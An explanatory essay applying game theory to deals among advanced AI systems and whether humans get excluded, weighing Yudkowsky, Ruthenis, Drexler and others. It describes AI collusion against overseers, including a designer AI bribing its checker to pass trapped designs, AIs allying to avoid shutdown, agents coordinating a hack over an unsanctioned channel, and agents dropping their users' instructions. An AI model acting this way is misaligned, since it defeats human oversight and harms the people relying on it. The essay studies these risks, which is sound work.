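# Games among advanced AI systems and whether humans are left out of them

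## Games, coalitions and four ways of being left out

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Economists and political scientists developed the theory to study firms, voters and states. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, because developers have begun to let these agents trade, negotiate and share work with one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on the world or deal with others.

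Much of this research concerns a multipolar world, one with several powerful AI systems or groups and no single dominant one. Humans could be players in their own right, owners or clients of the AIs, prey, or bystanders. Some writers expect advanced AIs to strike agreements that humans cannot join. Others think that rivalry among the AIs, law and trade, or AI representatives would keep humans involved. Still others expect competition to push humans aside without anyone having agreed to it. All of them use the same few concepts.

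### Equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, have promised to help each other, but nothing enforces the promise. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
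| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their word. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting.

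Repeating the game can help, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, but it does not always work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

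Another way out is a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can rely on. If A and B could each commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too, both would get 3. (Whether AIs could do this in ways that humans can't, such as by reading each other's code, is a separate question.) An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents bargain, the disagreement point is what each side gets if they don't reach a deal. A seller with a second buyer waiting has a better disagreement point than a seller without one, and can hold out for a higher price.

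### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of such dealings into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a mixture of the two is a disaster. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to make such failures rarer, except where agents have no time to communicate or where doing so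 takes too many resources.

Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents with different but partly overlapping goals end up with one result when another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Examples include war, lawsuits and the mutual defection in the table above. Collusion is cooperation among some players at the expense of others, usually in secret and where people wanted competition. The report's main real-world example is German petrol retailing, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

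One table can describe both of these last failures. If A and B are neighbouring states and cooperation means disarming, the bad result is 1, 1. If they are sellers and cooperation means keeping prices high, the bad result for their customers is 3, 3. The table leaves out the customers' losses because the customers are not players. For the same reason, a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to work together may make them more likely to collude, while training them to compete may lead to conflict.

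The taxonomy misses a case in which humans are left out. Suppose two AIs divide everything of value between themselves, openly and without waste. Nobody has miscoordinated, and there is no conflict in the report's sense, because giving humans anything would mean taking it from an AI. The deal is collusion only if the AIs were supposed to compete. Studying how value is divided, including who gets nothing, requires a different kind of model.

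### A game with two AIs and humanity

The basic units of cooperative game theory are coalitions, groups of players who act together and divide what they obtain. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) contrasts this branch with non-cooperative game theory, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and where players can reach only self-enforcing agreements. Cooperative game theory assumes that a coalition can form and has a certain total to share, and studies how much each player gets.

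Let the players be two AIs, A and B, and humanity, H. Each player alone gets 0. The table below shows how much each coalition can obtain in three versions of the game.

| A and B | A and H | B and H | All three | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 100 | A 40, B 40, H 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 | H 0; A and B share 100, at least 40 each |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 | none |

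The core is the set of divisions of the total that no coalition could improve on by breaking away. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and game theorists took it up in the 1950s. If v(S) is what coalition S can obtain on its own, a division belongs to the core when the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S).

In the version where A and B can make 80 without H, any division in the core must give the two of them at least 80 of the 100, so H gets at most 20. A and H can make 60 without B, so B gets at most 40, and by the same reasoning A gets at most 40. These maximums add up to 100, so each player must get the maximum, and the only division in the core is 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for H. A proposal of 45, 45, 10 would fail because A and H, who would get 55 between them, could leave, make 60 and split it 47 to 13.

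Each ceiling is the player's marginal contribution, the amount by which the total falls when that player is left out. This rule holds in general because the other players must together receive at least what they could obtain by themselves, which leaves player i at most v(everyone) − v(everyone except i). In *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff call this quantity "added value" and say that under unfettered competition nobody gets more than their added value. Brandenburger and Stuart prove a version of the rule for firms, under certain conditions, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*.

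Humanity's marginal contribution limits its share but does not guarantee it that much. Humanity gets the full 20 in this game only because A and B compete for it. Suppose the two AIs first agree never to deal with H separately. Then neither AI can make anything with H alone, but all three together can still make 100. Humanity's marginal contribution remains 20, but every share for H from 0 to 20 is now in the core, and the outcome depends on how well each side bargains. The AIs have a motive to make this pact, because under open competition they got 80 between them, the same amount they could have made without humans.

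Now suppose A and B can make 100 by themselves, while either AI can make only 40 with H. Humanity's marginal contribution is 0, and so is its share in every core division. Its presence still affects how the AIs divide the 100, because it gives each of them a fallback. If B offered A only 30, A could leave and make 40 with H, so neither AI can end up with less than 40 or more than 60.

If each AI can make 60 with H instead of 40, the core is empty. A and B must again receive all 100, which leaves H with 0. But A and B will each accept no less than 60, since either could make that much with H, and those demands add up to 120. If A and B settle on 50 each, H can offer A 55 of the 60 that they would make together and keep 5. B, now with nothing, offers A 60 of the 100 that those two can make. H then offers B 45 and keeps 15. A, now left out, offers B an even split of 100, which returns the players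 to where they began. Humans add nothing to the total in this game, but each AI has a reason to seek a deal with them whenever the other AI has the better deal.

If A and B can make the full total of 100 without humans, the core is empty once each AI could make more than 50 with humans as its only partner. This follows from a general test that Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found independently in the 1960s. When three players get nothing alone and no pair can make more than all three can, the test is to add up what the three pairs can make and halve the sum. If the result exceeds what all three can make together, no division satisfies every pair. The three versions give 100, 90 and 110 against a total of 100, which is why the first has a single stable division, the second a range and the third none.

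Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability, which does not guarantee humans a good result. In the cycle above, H's share goes from 0 to 5, back to 0, up to 15 and back to 0. Where bargaining stops depends on who makes the offers and whether anyone can make a deal final. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of bargaining among countries, likewise distinguishes the stable divisions from the one that negotiators will reach, and uses a specific bargaining procedure to predict the latter.

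The same study restates a classical result about all-or-nothing games, in which a coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. The core of such a game is empty unless some players are indispensable, in which case they take everything. If any two of A, B and H could win, no division of the prize would be stable. If winning required H and at least one AI, humanity would take the whole prize. The outcome for humans therefore depends heavily on whether they hold something that AIs cannot get elsewhere, and for how long.

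### What the model assumes, and how humans can drop out

The model's most important assumption is that every coalition can make binding agreements. *Stability and Allocation in a Three-player Game* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) defines a cooperative game as one in which players can write and enforce such agreements. For A, B and H, this means that humans and AIs can hold each other to a deal as firmly as two AIs can.

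Serrano points out two more assumptions, that players can transfer payoff to one another at a fixed rate, as if in money, and that outsiders cannot reduce what a coalition obtains. The second rules out theft, sabotage and war. If A and B could seize what B and H produced, or disable the people who produced it, the 60 in the table would mean little. The game also starts everyone at 0, whereas people now own nearly everything. Humanity's share would be at least whatever it could keep without a deal.

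Treating humanity as one player also overstates humans' bargaining position. Brandenburger and Nalebuff give the example of glass for laptop screens. Glass has enormous added value because there would be no laptops without it, but several firms make it, so the added value of any one firm tends to be pennies. If humans competed with one another to serve the AIs, each person's added value could likewise be close to nothing, even if their joint added value were large.

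There are four distinct ways humans might end up with no part in the agreements that settle the outcome, or no influence on them.

Humans may have nothing the AIs need. This is the case the model captures, in the version where H adds nothing and neither AI can make much with H alone. Humans are free to sign any contract they like, but nobody has a reason to pay them.

Humans may be unable to join an agreement even though they have something to offer. The AIs might be able to verify each other's promises but not a human government's, or humans might have no way to verify an AI's. Hammond and colleagues list difficulty making credible commitments as a risk factor, and note that it can block mutual gains between humans and AIs as well as among AIs. In the version of the game where humans add 20, they would get nothing if they could not enter binding deals, and the 20 would not be produced.

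Humans may take part only through agents they cannot check. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Even in this friendly market with small stakes, people could not tell that they had done worse. An agent can also bargain away its user's aims. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, some of them held a performance contest to settle the conflict, and the losers gave up their users' instructions.

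Finally, humans may be too slow. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt by themselves to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep humans in the loop, and Anthropic expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. A person might then own something the agents want and have the legal right to sign, but be unable to respond before the deal closes.

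## The view that AIs will make agreements with each other and leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known statement of this view in 2022, in points 34 and 35 of a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He imagines humanity sharing the world with twenty superintelligences that have different goals, each far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. He writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the twenty to cooperate with each other but not with humans. In his argument, each can work out what the others will do by reasoning about their code, but humans cannot take part because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

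Point 35 concerns the plan of using one AI to police another. Suppose one AI designs molecular machinery for humans and a second AI checks the design for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The plan assumes the checker has no reason to protect the designer, but the designer can give it one by committing to share half the universe with any checker that passes its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it passes them. Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs no unusual decision theory, in which the designer hides code in the blueprint for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker can read that code and find its own share, but the humans learn only that the design passed.

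The designer loses little by offering the bribe, because the half of the universe it keeps is far more than it would get if the checker reported it. To keep the checker honest, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe and convince it that they would deliver.

Yudkowsky does not think every possible set of AIs would behave this way. In a later discussion, he said nobody should expect a formal proof that they would, since some conceivable group of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the rest. He also accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he worries about relying on them because they could not stop somebody from building stronger ones a few months later.

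He and Nate Soares restated the case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their best guess, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, is that one AI will pull ahead of the others, but they think it makes little difference to humans whether one AI or a group carries out a plan to take power. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they argue that two AIs that agree to respect each other's belongings don't need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could offer little resistance.

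Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without harming its reputation with other AIs, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they would not need to judge a partner's honesty by its past conduct. The hen analogy assumes that AIs would not count taking from humans as theft. That assumption could be wrong if AIs learn to deal with one another under rules that also protect people.

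### Agreements that cost less

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs, but they have to deal with managers and staff who do not want quite what the owners want. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to serve them both. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he made the broader claim that AIs would probably be able to coordinate at much lower cost than humans can, and on a larger scale.

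In the version of the game with two AIs and humanity where humanity adds 20, a pact between A and B never to deal with H separately is worth at most 20 to them. They have a reason to make the pact if policing it costs 2, but not if it costs 25, in which case H keeps the 20. With twenty AIs, there are many more parties to watch, and any one of them might profit by breaking the pact. Such a pact would be expensive for a group of human firms to police, but it might not be for AIs if Dai is right about scale.

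Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let humans switch them off or change how they work. Dai argues that a corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that was not corrigible, or that answered to different people, because the other AI would have to accept the right of the corrigible AI's overseers to intervene. He infers that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. If he is right, the AIs that humans control most firmly would be the least attractive partners, and a coalition of AIs would tend to form without them.

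Readers of Dai's argument raised several objections. People have bodies, which makes it hard to hide after breaking a promise, but a program that can copy itself anywhere might break one and disappear. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, which would make them harder for each other to predict. And two parties who can enforce any deal still have to agree on how to split the gains. Dai replied that enforcement seems to be the larger problem in human organisations, and that designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution did. That range should include minds that coordinate far better than humans, and competition would favour them. This argument concerns where AI development ends up, and leaves open how long AIs would spend at levels where their agreements are no more reliable than those of people.

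### From similar reasoning to more frequent talks

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. He addresses a plan for developers who have several AIs of similar ability and suspect that all of them are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended. The developers put the AIs in what is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does best by betraying the others to humans, and hope that the AIs will betray one another.

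Ruthenis argues that better thinkers think more alike. For a given goal and situation, some action offers the best chance of success. Poor reasoners miss it in many different ways, while good reasoners tend to find it, so the AIs' methods should converge as they improve. Each AI could then predict the others much as a person could predict an exact copy of himself. An AI that decided to betray the others would know that they were deciding the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. Either both players cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so the AIs cooperate. They can do this without exchanging messages, so their supervisors have nothing to intercept.

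Humans cannot join because they do not share the method, and because the AIs cannot predict them nearly as well. Ruthenis compares the AIs to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interviews. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like a liar, although the other two meant him no harm.

Evidence from existing AIs does not support the claim that similar reasoning leads to cooperation. The agents in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shared a strategy and still defected. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot games of this kind when nothing helps them cooperate, whether or not they reason at length first. Ruthenis is writing about much more capable systems, so these results do not refute him, but they do indicate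 that similarity is not enough. Each AI must also know that the others are similar and treat its own choice as evidence of theirs.

He also expects superintelligences to learn how to specify their own goals exactly, so that they could build a successor that serves a weighted mixture of those goals and hand it their resources. He argues that humans could not sign such a treaty, because they could not tell from the successor's code whether it would serve them. If they could tell, they would have built an AI that shared their goals in the first place, and would not be trying to play AIs off against each other. One of the AIs could teach humans how to check the code, but then the AIs would have to share with another party. If humans tried to force an AI to reveal the method, it could give them a convincing fake.

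Humans are shut out of agreements that depend on reading code, but people often make deals with parties whose minds they cannot read, using deposits, courts and payment in stages. Ruthenis's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that ordinary deals would disadvantage humans. He argues for this claim without assuming that AIs think alike or read one another's code.

He claims that the parties who talk with each other most often end up settling matters between themselves. His examples include oligarchs who fear and hate each other but together exploit a population, and rival empires that together enslaved native peoples. In each case the powerful could negotiate with one another faster and more fully than they could with the weak, or than the weak could among themselves. Every extra round of talks gives a party another chance to defend its interests, answer a rival's offer or trade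 a concession on one matter for a gain on another, so the final deal favours whoever was present for most of the rounds.

### The two colonial powers and the tribe

Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land two industrial nations both want. The nations are old enemies and care much less about the tribe than about each other. A clever member of the tribe knows where the resources are, so he meets both sides, passes some of each side's information to the other and then picks one. He offers to lead the other nation into a trap in return for protection and a share of the prosperity.

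The offer is sensible and the tribe asks for little in return, so the chosen nation considers it. Before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times, because the two nations are also negotiating over trade and other territory. In one of these arguments, the chosen nation gains an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes its rival. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. After a few more such exchanges, both nations know about the scheme, and the rival makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not match even if it were present. The two nations still hate each other and neither planned to work together against the tribe, but they make a deal that leaves it worse off.

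Ruthenis thinks humans would be in the same position with an AI. They might offer it two more paperclips today for honest work while it was bargaining with other AIs over how to divide the galaxy. If covering for another AI could win it one more star system, the humans' offer would be too small to matter.

The history of colonisation gives this view partial support. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But one reader objected to Ruthenis that colonisers mostly raced and fought one another, and that local peoples took sides. The reader pointed out that in North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis replied by asking how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. The reader had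 claimed only that outcomes varied a great deal.

Other cases suggest that a weaker party's usefulness matters at least as much as how often it gets to talk. The Tlaxcalans supplied Hernán Cortés with thousands of soldiers he could not replace in his war against the Aztecs, and they kept a measure of self-government under Spanish rule. Siam was a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina, and it stayed independent, though it gave up territory to both empires. Neither had better access to the negotiations than its neighbours did. In the terms of coalition games, each had something to add, or at least gave one strong party a fallback against another.

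Frequent talks do not guarantee peace among the strong. The great powers of Europe had embassies in one another's capitals in July 1914 and still went to war. Afterwards, the victors divided Germany's African colonies among themselves and gave the colonised peoples no place in the settlement. AIs could likewise fail to keep peace with each other and still exclude humans from whatever arrangement followed.

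### Why different goals do not prevent an alliance

Two misaligned AIs can agree about what to avoid even if one wants to fill the universe with staples and the other with paperclips. The hope of dividing AIs rests partly on the expectation that their goals would conflict in this way. Suppose A and B could either remove humans from power at once and flip a coin for control of everything, or wait and give humans time to switch both of them off. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

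| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Exactly opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| A controls everything | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B controls everything | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A and B flip a coin for control | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

If the two AIs have unrelated goals, A gets nothing it wants from a universe of paperclips or from one run by humans, so it values both at 0. The coin flip is worth 0.5 to each AI. If waiting carries a 30 per cent risk that humans switch both off, and otherwise leads to the same coin flip, waiting is worth only 0.35, so both AIs do better by acting together immediately.

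In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Two AIs with unrelated goals are not in such a game, because their payoffs add up to 1 if either of them wins and to 0 if humans switch them both off. If their goals are exactly opposed, the total is always 0. For each AI, the other's victory is then as bad as its own would be good, so it is indifferent between both being switched off and a coin flip to decide which of them wins. Yudkowsky grants that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thinks that building such a pair would take far more control over AIs' goals than anyone has.

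Even a temporary alliance between AIs could leave humans out, because it would only have to last until humans had lost power. Some critics argue that any such alliance would break down, since each AI wants everything and the stronger will eventually turn on the weaker. They may be right, but an AI that values half the universe nearly as much as the whole has good reason to share peacefully and avoid the risk of war.

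A more serious difficulty is that A could instead help humans against B. Suppose that A and the humans together would beat B with a probability of 0.9, that humans promise A 80 per cent of everything, and that A values a share in proportion to its size. Helping humans is then worth 0.72 to A, compared with 0.5 for the pact with B. B could respond with a better offer, and the bidding would continue without settling, as it does in the game with an empty core. The coin-flip argument therefore shows that two AIs can gain by joining forces against humans, but not that this is the best alliance open to either of them.

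The outcome of the bidding depends on whose promises can be trusted. A would have to trust humans not to switch it off once B was gone, and humans would have to trust A after it had become more powerful. The pact between the AIs has a similar weakness, since the AI that lost the coin flip could reject the result and fight. The argument favours an alliance of AIs if they can make binding commitments to each other but not equally firm deals with humans. If AIs are no better than people at making binding commitments, it favours neither side.

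### The premises and the evidence on them

The view depends on four premises: the AIs have misaligned goals, they are comparable in power, their agreements hold, and humans add little that the AIs want.

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what would follow if the premise about goals were partly false. They write that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might win humanity a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near able to do this even 10 per cent of the time, so making more AIs does not help. The reader who objected to the colonial analogy expects partly aligned AIs to form a natural coalition around human interests and the misaligned ones to ally against it, much like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Both sides agree that AIs that cared about people would bargain on their behalf, but they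 disagree about how likely developers are to produce any, which is a question about training and testing AIs rather than about game theory.

The view requires power among the AIs to be even enough that they need each other's agreement, since a single dominant AI would not need to bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards expecting one AI to pull ahead, because AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each almost alone in their class when they appeared. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that an AI that improved itself would probably not get far enough ahead to dominate before its rivals caught up, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and the leading developers are close together. He also expects weaker AIs to ally against any AI that threatened to dominate. AIs that can form such alliances could also use that skill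 to exclude humans, or they could include humans in an alliance against a dominant AI.

Evidence on whether agreements among AIs hold has grown since 2022, but it is mixed. The Cooperative AI Foundation found that recent models defect in one-shot games when they have no outside help. Yet in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents for competing sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Sellers compete repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that cuts its price. A pact to take power from humans offers much weaker protection against betrayal, because an AI that betrays its partner at the end may leave nobody able to punish it. Such a pact would need a commitment that holds even when there is no next round.

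In 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says there were about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Help peer*, reads the episode as evidence against a natural solidarity among AIs. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but might be useful later if the group found a general method. The agents also came to suspect that there was an impostor among them. Goedecke's reading fits Yudkowsky's argument better than Goedecke suggests, because Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences also cooperate for advantage. But these agents all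 came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence of whether AIs with conflicting goals would keep a bargain.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that having something to sell would not be enough for humans to get a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Offering Arnault a biscuit in exchange would not help, even if he would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he could buy the same biscuit elsewhere for much less. The price depends on what the buyer's other options cost. This is the rule about marginal contribution applied to a case where humans contribute almost nothing.

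This view rests on a forecast that humans will have little to offer AIs. Today, people own and run the data centres, chip factories and power stations that AIs depend on, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to deal with them. The order of events matters because AIs that learned to make firm agreements while they still needed human labour and equipment would each have a reason to bid for human help against the others. If they learned only after robots and automated factories had replaced that labour, humans would have little left to offer.

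## The view that rivalry among AIs gives humans allies

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks a conspiracy of AIs against humans would be hard to sustain. He argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defended it against Yudkowsky in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). If he is right, an AI invited to join a plot has reason to doubt its partners, and people can hope that some AIs will refuse, inform on the others or side with humans.

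### Why a conspiracy might not hold

A plot among many AIs can fail because one of them reveals it. Suppose each member keeps the secret with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. A plot of five then stays secret with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a plot of twenty with probability of about 0.12. Drexler thinks the number of participants is one of six conditions that make collusion easier or harder, though he gives no figures like these.

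| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to take part | many do |
| Defectors | the plot can succeed without everyone | one refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share a history and objectives | they differ, or have opposed objectives |
| Communication | any system can reach any other | few channels connect them |
| Repetition | they deal with each other often and see what the others did | each decides once and sees little |
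| Shared knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | each is unsure what the others know |

Repeated interaction lets systems punish a partner that cheats. Shared knowledge matters because an AI that does not know whether the others would welcome a plot may propose it to the wrong partner and expose itself.

AIs with the same training and aims can guess each other's decisions, so Ruthenis expects them to cooperate without exchanging messages. Systems with different knowledge and roles would guess less accurately, and a plan that helped one might harm another. Drexler expects developers to build varied systems for ordinary commercial reasons, since a second opinion is more useful from a different kind of system.

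Drexler also argues that highly capable systems need not have lasting goals. The 2019 report describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform some task, and treats agents as one kind of product among many. A translation service could be far better than any human translator without having plans for the world. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a newsletter from November 2025, he argues that AI systems differ from organisms because they are selected differently. Evolution favoured organisms that survived, whereas training adjusts a model to do better at tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, and the model's survival is not part of the objective. A system without lasting goals would have no use for half the universe, so the bribe in Yudkowsky's story about staples and paperclips would not work on it.

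People can still build agents with lasting goals. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises this objection and argues that anyone able to build aligned general AIs could probably build misaligned agents with the same methods. Drexler accepts that such agents are a serious concern and expects them to appear in a world that already has powerful AI services. Short-term goals may also be enough for collusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had separate tasks but still found reasons to help one another for several days.

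### The exchange with Yudkowsky

When Drexler published his argument online in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that if twenty AIs far smarter than humans would all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to expect that humans can prevent it. He argued that the AIs could cooperate without any ingenious trick. Each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, given the range of minds they might have, and cooperate whenever the estimate was high enough.

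In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answered that Yudkowsky was describing smart entities in general and had not addressed the conditions Drexler had proposed. He wrote that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He claimed that some groups of highly capable systems would not collude, and an example of a group that would collude does not refute this. He added that the claim does not depend on limiting how intelligent the systems are.

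The AI researcher Adam Jermyn thought this standard of proof was unhelpful, because people choosing between approaches need to know which is likely to work. He thought copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude, and he knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need careful treatment and that for some purposes people should count many copies as a single source of information. Developers do run many copies of the same model. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that the copies of ChatGPT are identical and have the same values and memories. This looks more like one agent than like Drexler's varied collection of services, so many copies of a model may add only one player to the game.

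Drexler and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different questions. Drexler was describing systems that developers could build, while Yudkowsky was asking what developers would get from current training methods before somebody built something stronger. Drexler agreed that "the key question" was how weaker AIs could protect people from stronger ones. He answered that weaker systems could help design and build physical defences in advance. The defenders would move first and have far more resources, so a stronger AI that arrived later could achieve little, whatever it planned.

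Yudkowsky also objected that AIs used to catch each other's deceptions have to be good at reasoning about minds and about lying, which are the skills they would need to conspire. He thought people would be much safer with a single AI that considered only one engineering problem, though he did not expect that to work either.

Drexler's best point is that collusion depends on conditions that people can influence. Yudkowsky's best point is that any incentive to betray the group must still work on AIs that are much better than we are at finding alternatives. Neither point establishes how capable AIs must become before the conditions in the table stop mattering. For example, AIs that could read one another's code would have much less need for repeated interaction or a shared history in order to collude.

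### An AI that informs on the others

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued more directly that humans could find allies. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AIs take over and kill everyone by 2030 unless developers slow down. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could at least fit buildings with filters and sensors against a biological attack.

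Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his objections as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He doubted that there would be a friendly second-strongest AI, because he thought a company that took the time to align its AI would probably fall more than three months behind its rivals. He feared that a six-month lag would be enough to lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeovers, replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so six months might not matter much. The alignment researcher Abram Demski raised the separate problem that, if the best AIs were allied with each other, humans would depend on those same AIs for their defences, and the AIs could supply poor ones.

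These arguments assume that humans need an aligned AI on their side, but a commenter called GideonF suggested that a misaligned one could also be an ally. It could use humans' resources to defeat two other AIs in return for, say, 80 per cent of everything, instead of splitting everything three ways with those AIs. Davidson developed the idea in an exchange with Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk. Finnveden had argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans, since a single faction that sided with humans could "dob in all the others".

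The plot stays secret only if every member keeps quiet, so humans need only one informer. An AI that suspects a partner will inform also has a reason to inform first, because otherwise it risks being switched off with the rest while the partner collects the reward.

Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals but did not think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of all future resources would prevent one, he put the chance that humans would make that offer below 50 per cent. He also said that giving up that share would itself be a serious loss.

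Davidson thought humans might be able to make more believable promises than the AIs could. Humans can draw on legal institutions they already have reasons to uphold, while AIs plotting to seize power are planning to lie and break the law, which gives them reason to distrust each other. He compared them to revolutionary factions that turn on each other after winning. He added that a few people could offer the payment without everyone agreeing to it. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly give an AI legal rights that others would be unlikely to reverse, though an AI with modest wants might be content with a large bitcoin wallet. He also expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not have to rely on each other's promises.

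Ruthenis, who took part in the same debate, rejected the whole idea. He argued that humans could neither verify nor enforce the deal, so a superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them.

This objection is strongest when humans have to hand over power now in exchange for good behaviour later. An informer, however, does its part first. Once humans have the evidence and have switched off the other AIs, the informer cannot undo that gain by behaving badly later, although humans still have to deal with the informer itself.

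Humans would also have to be able to tell whether an AI's accusation was true. Finnveden expects that, at some level of AI capability, they could no longer judge which factions were misaligned, because they could not get the evidence or follow the arguments. Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Misaligned AIs might avoid plots that left such evidence, but that would give them fewer options. A misaligned AI could also collect a reward for informing by accusing an honest rival.

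### One AI's choice between a plot and an offer

In GideonF's example, humans offer 80 per cent of everything, which Finnveden thinks is unlikely. Whether a much smaller offer would be enough depends on how promising the plot looks and how much an AI values a larger share over a smaller one.

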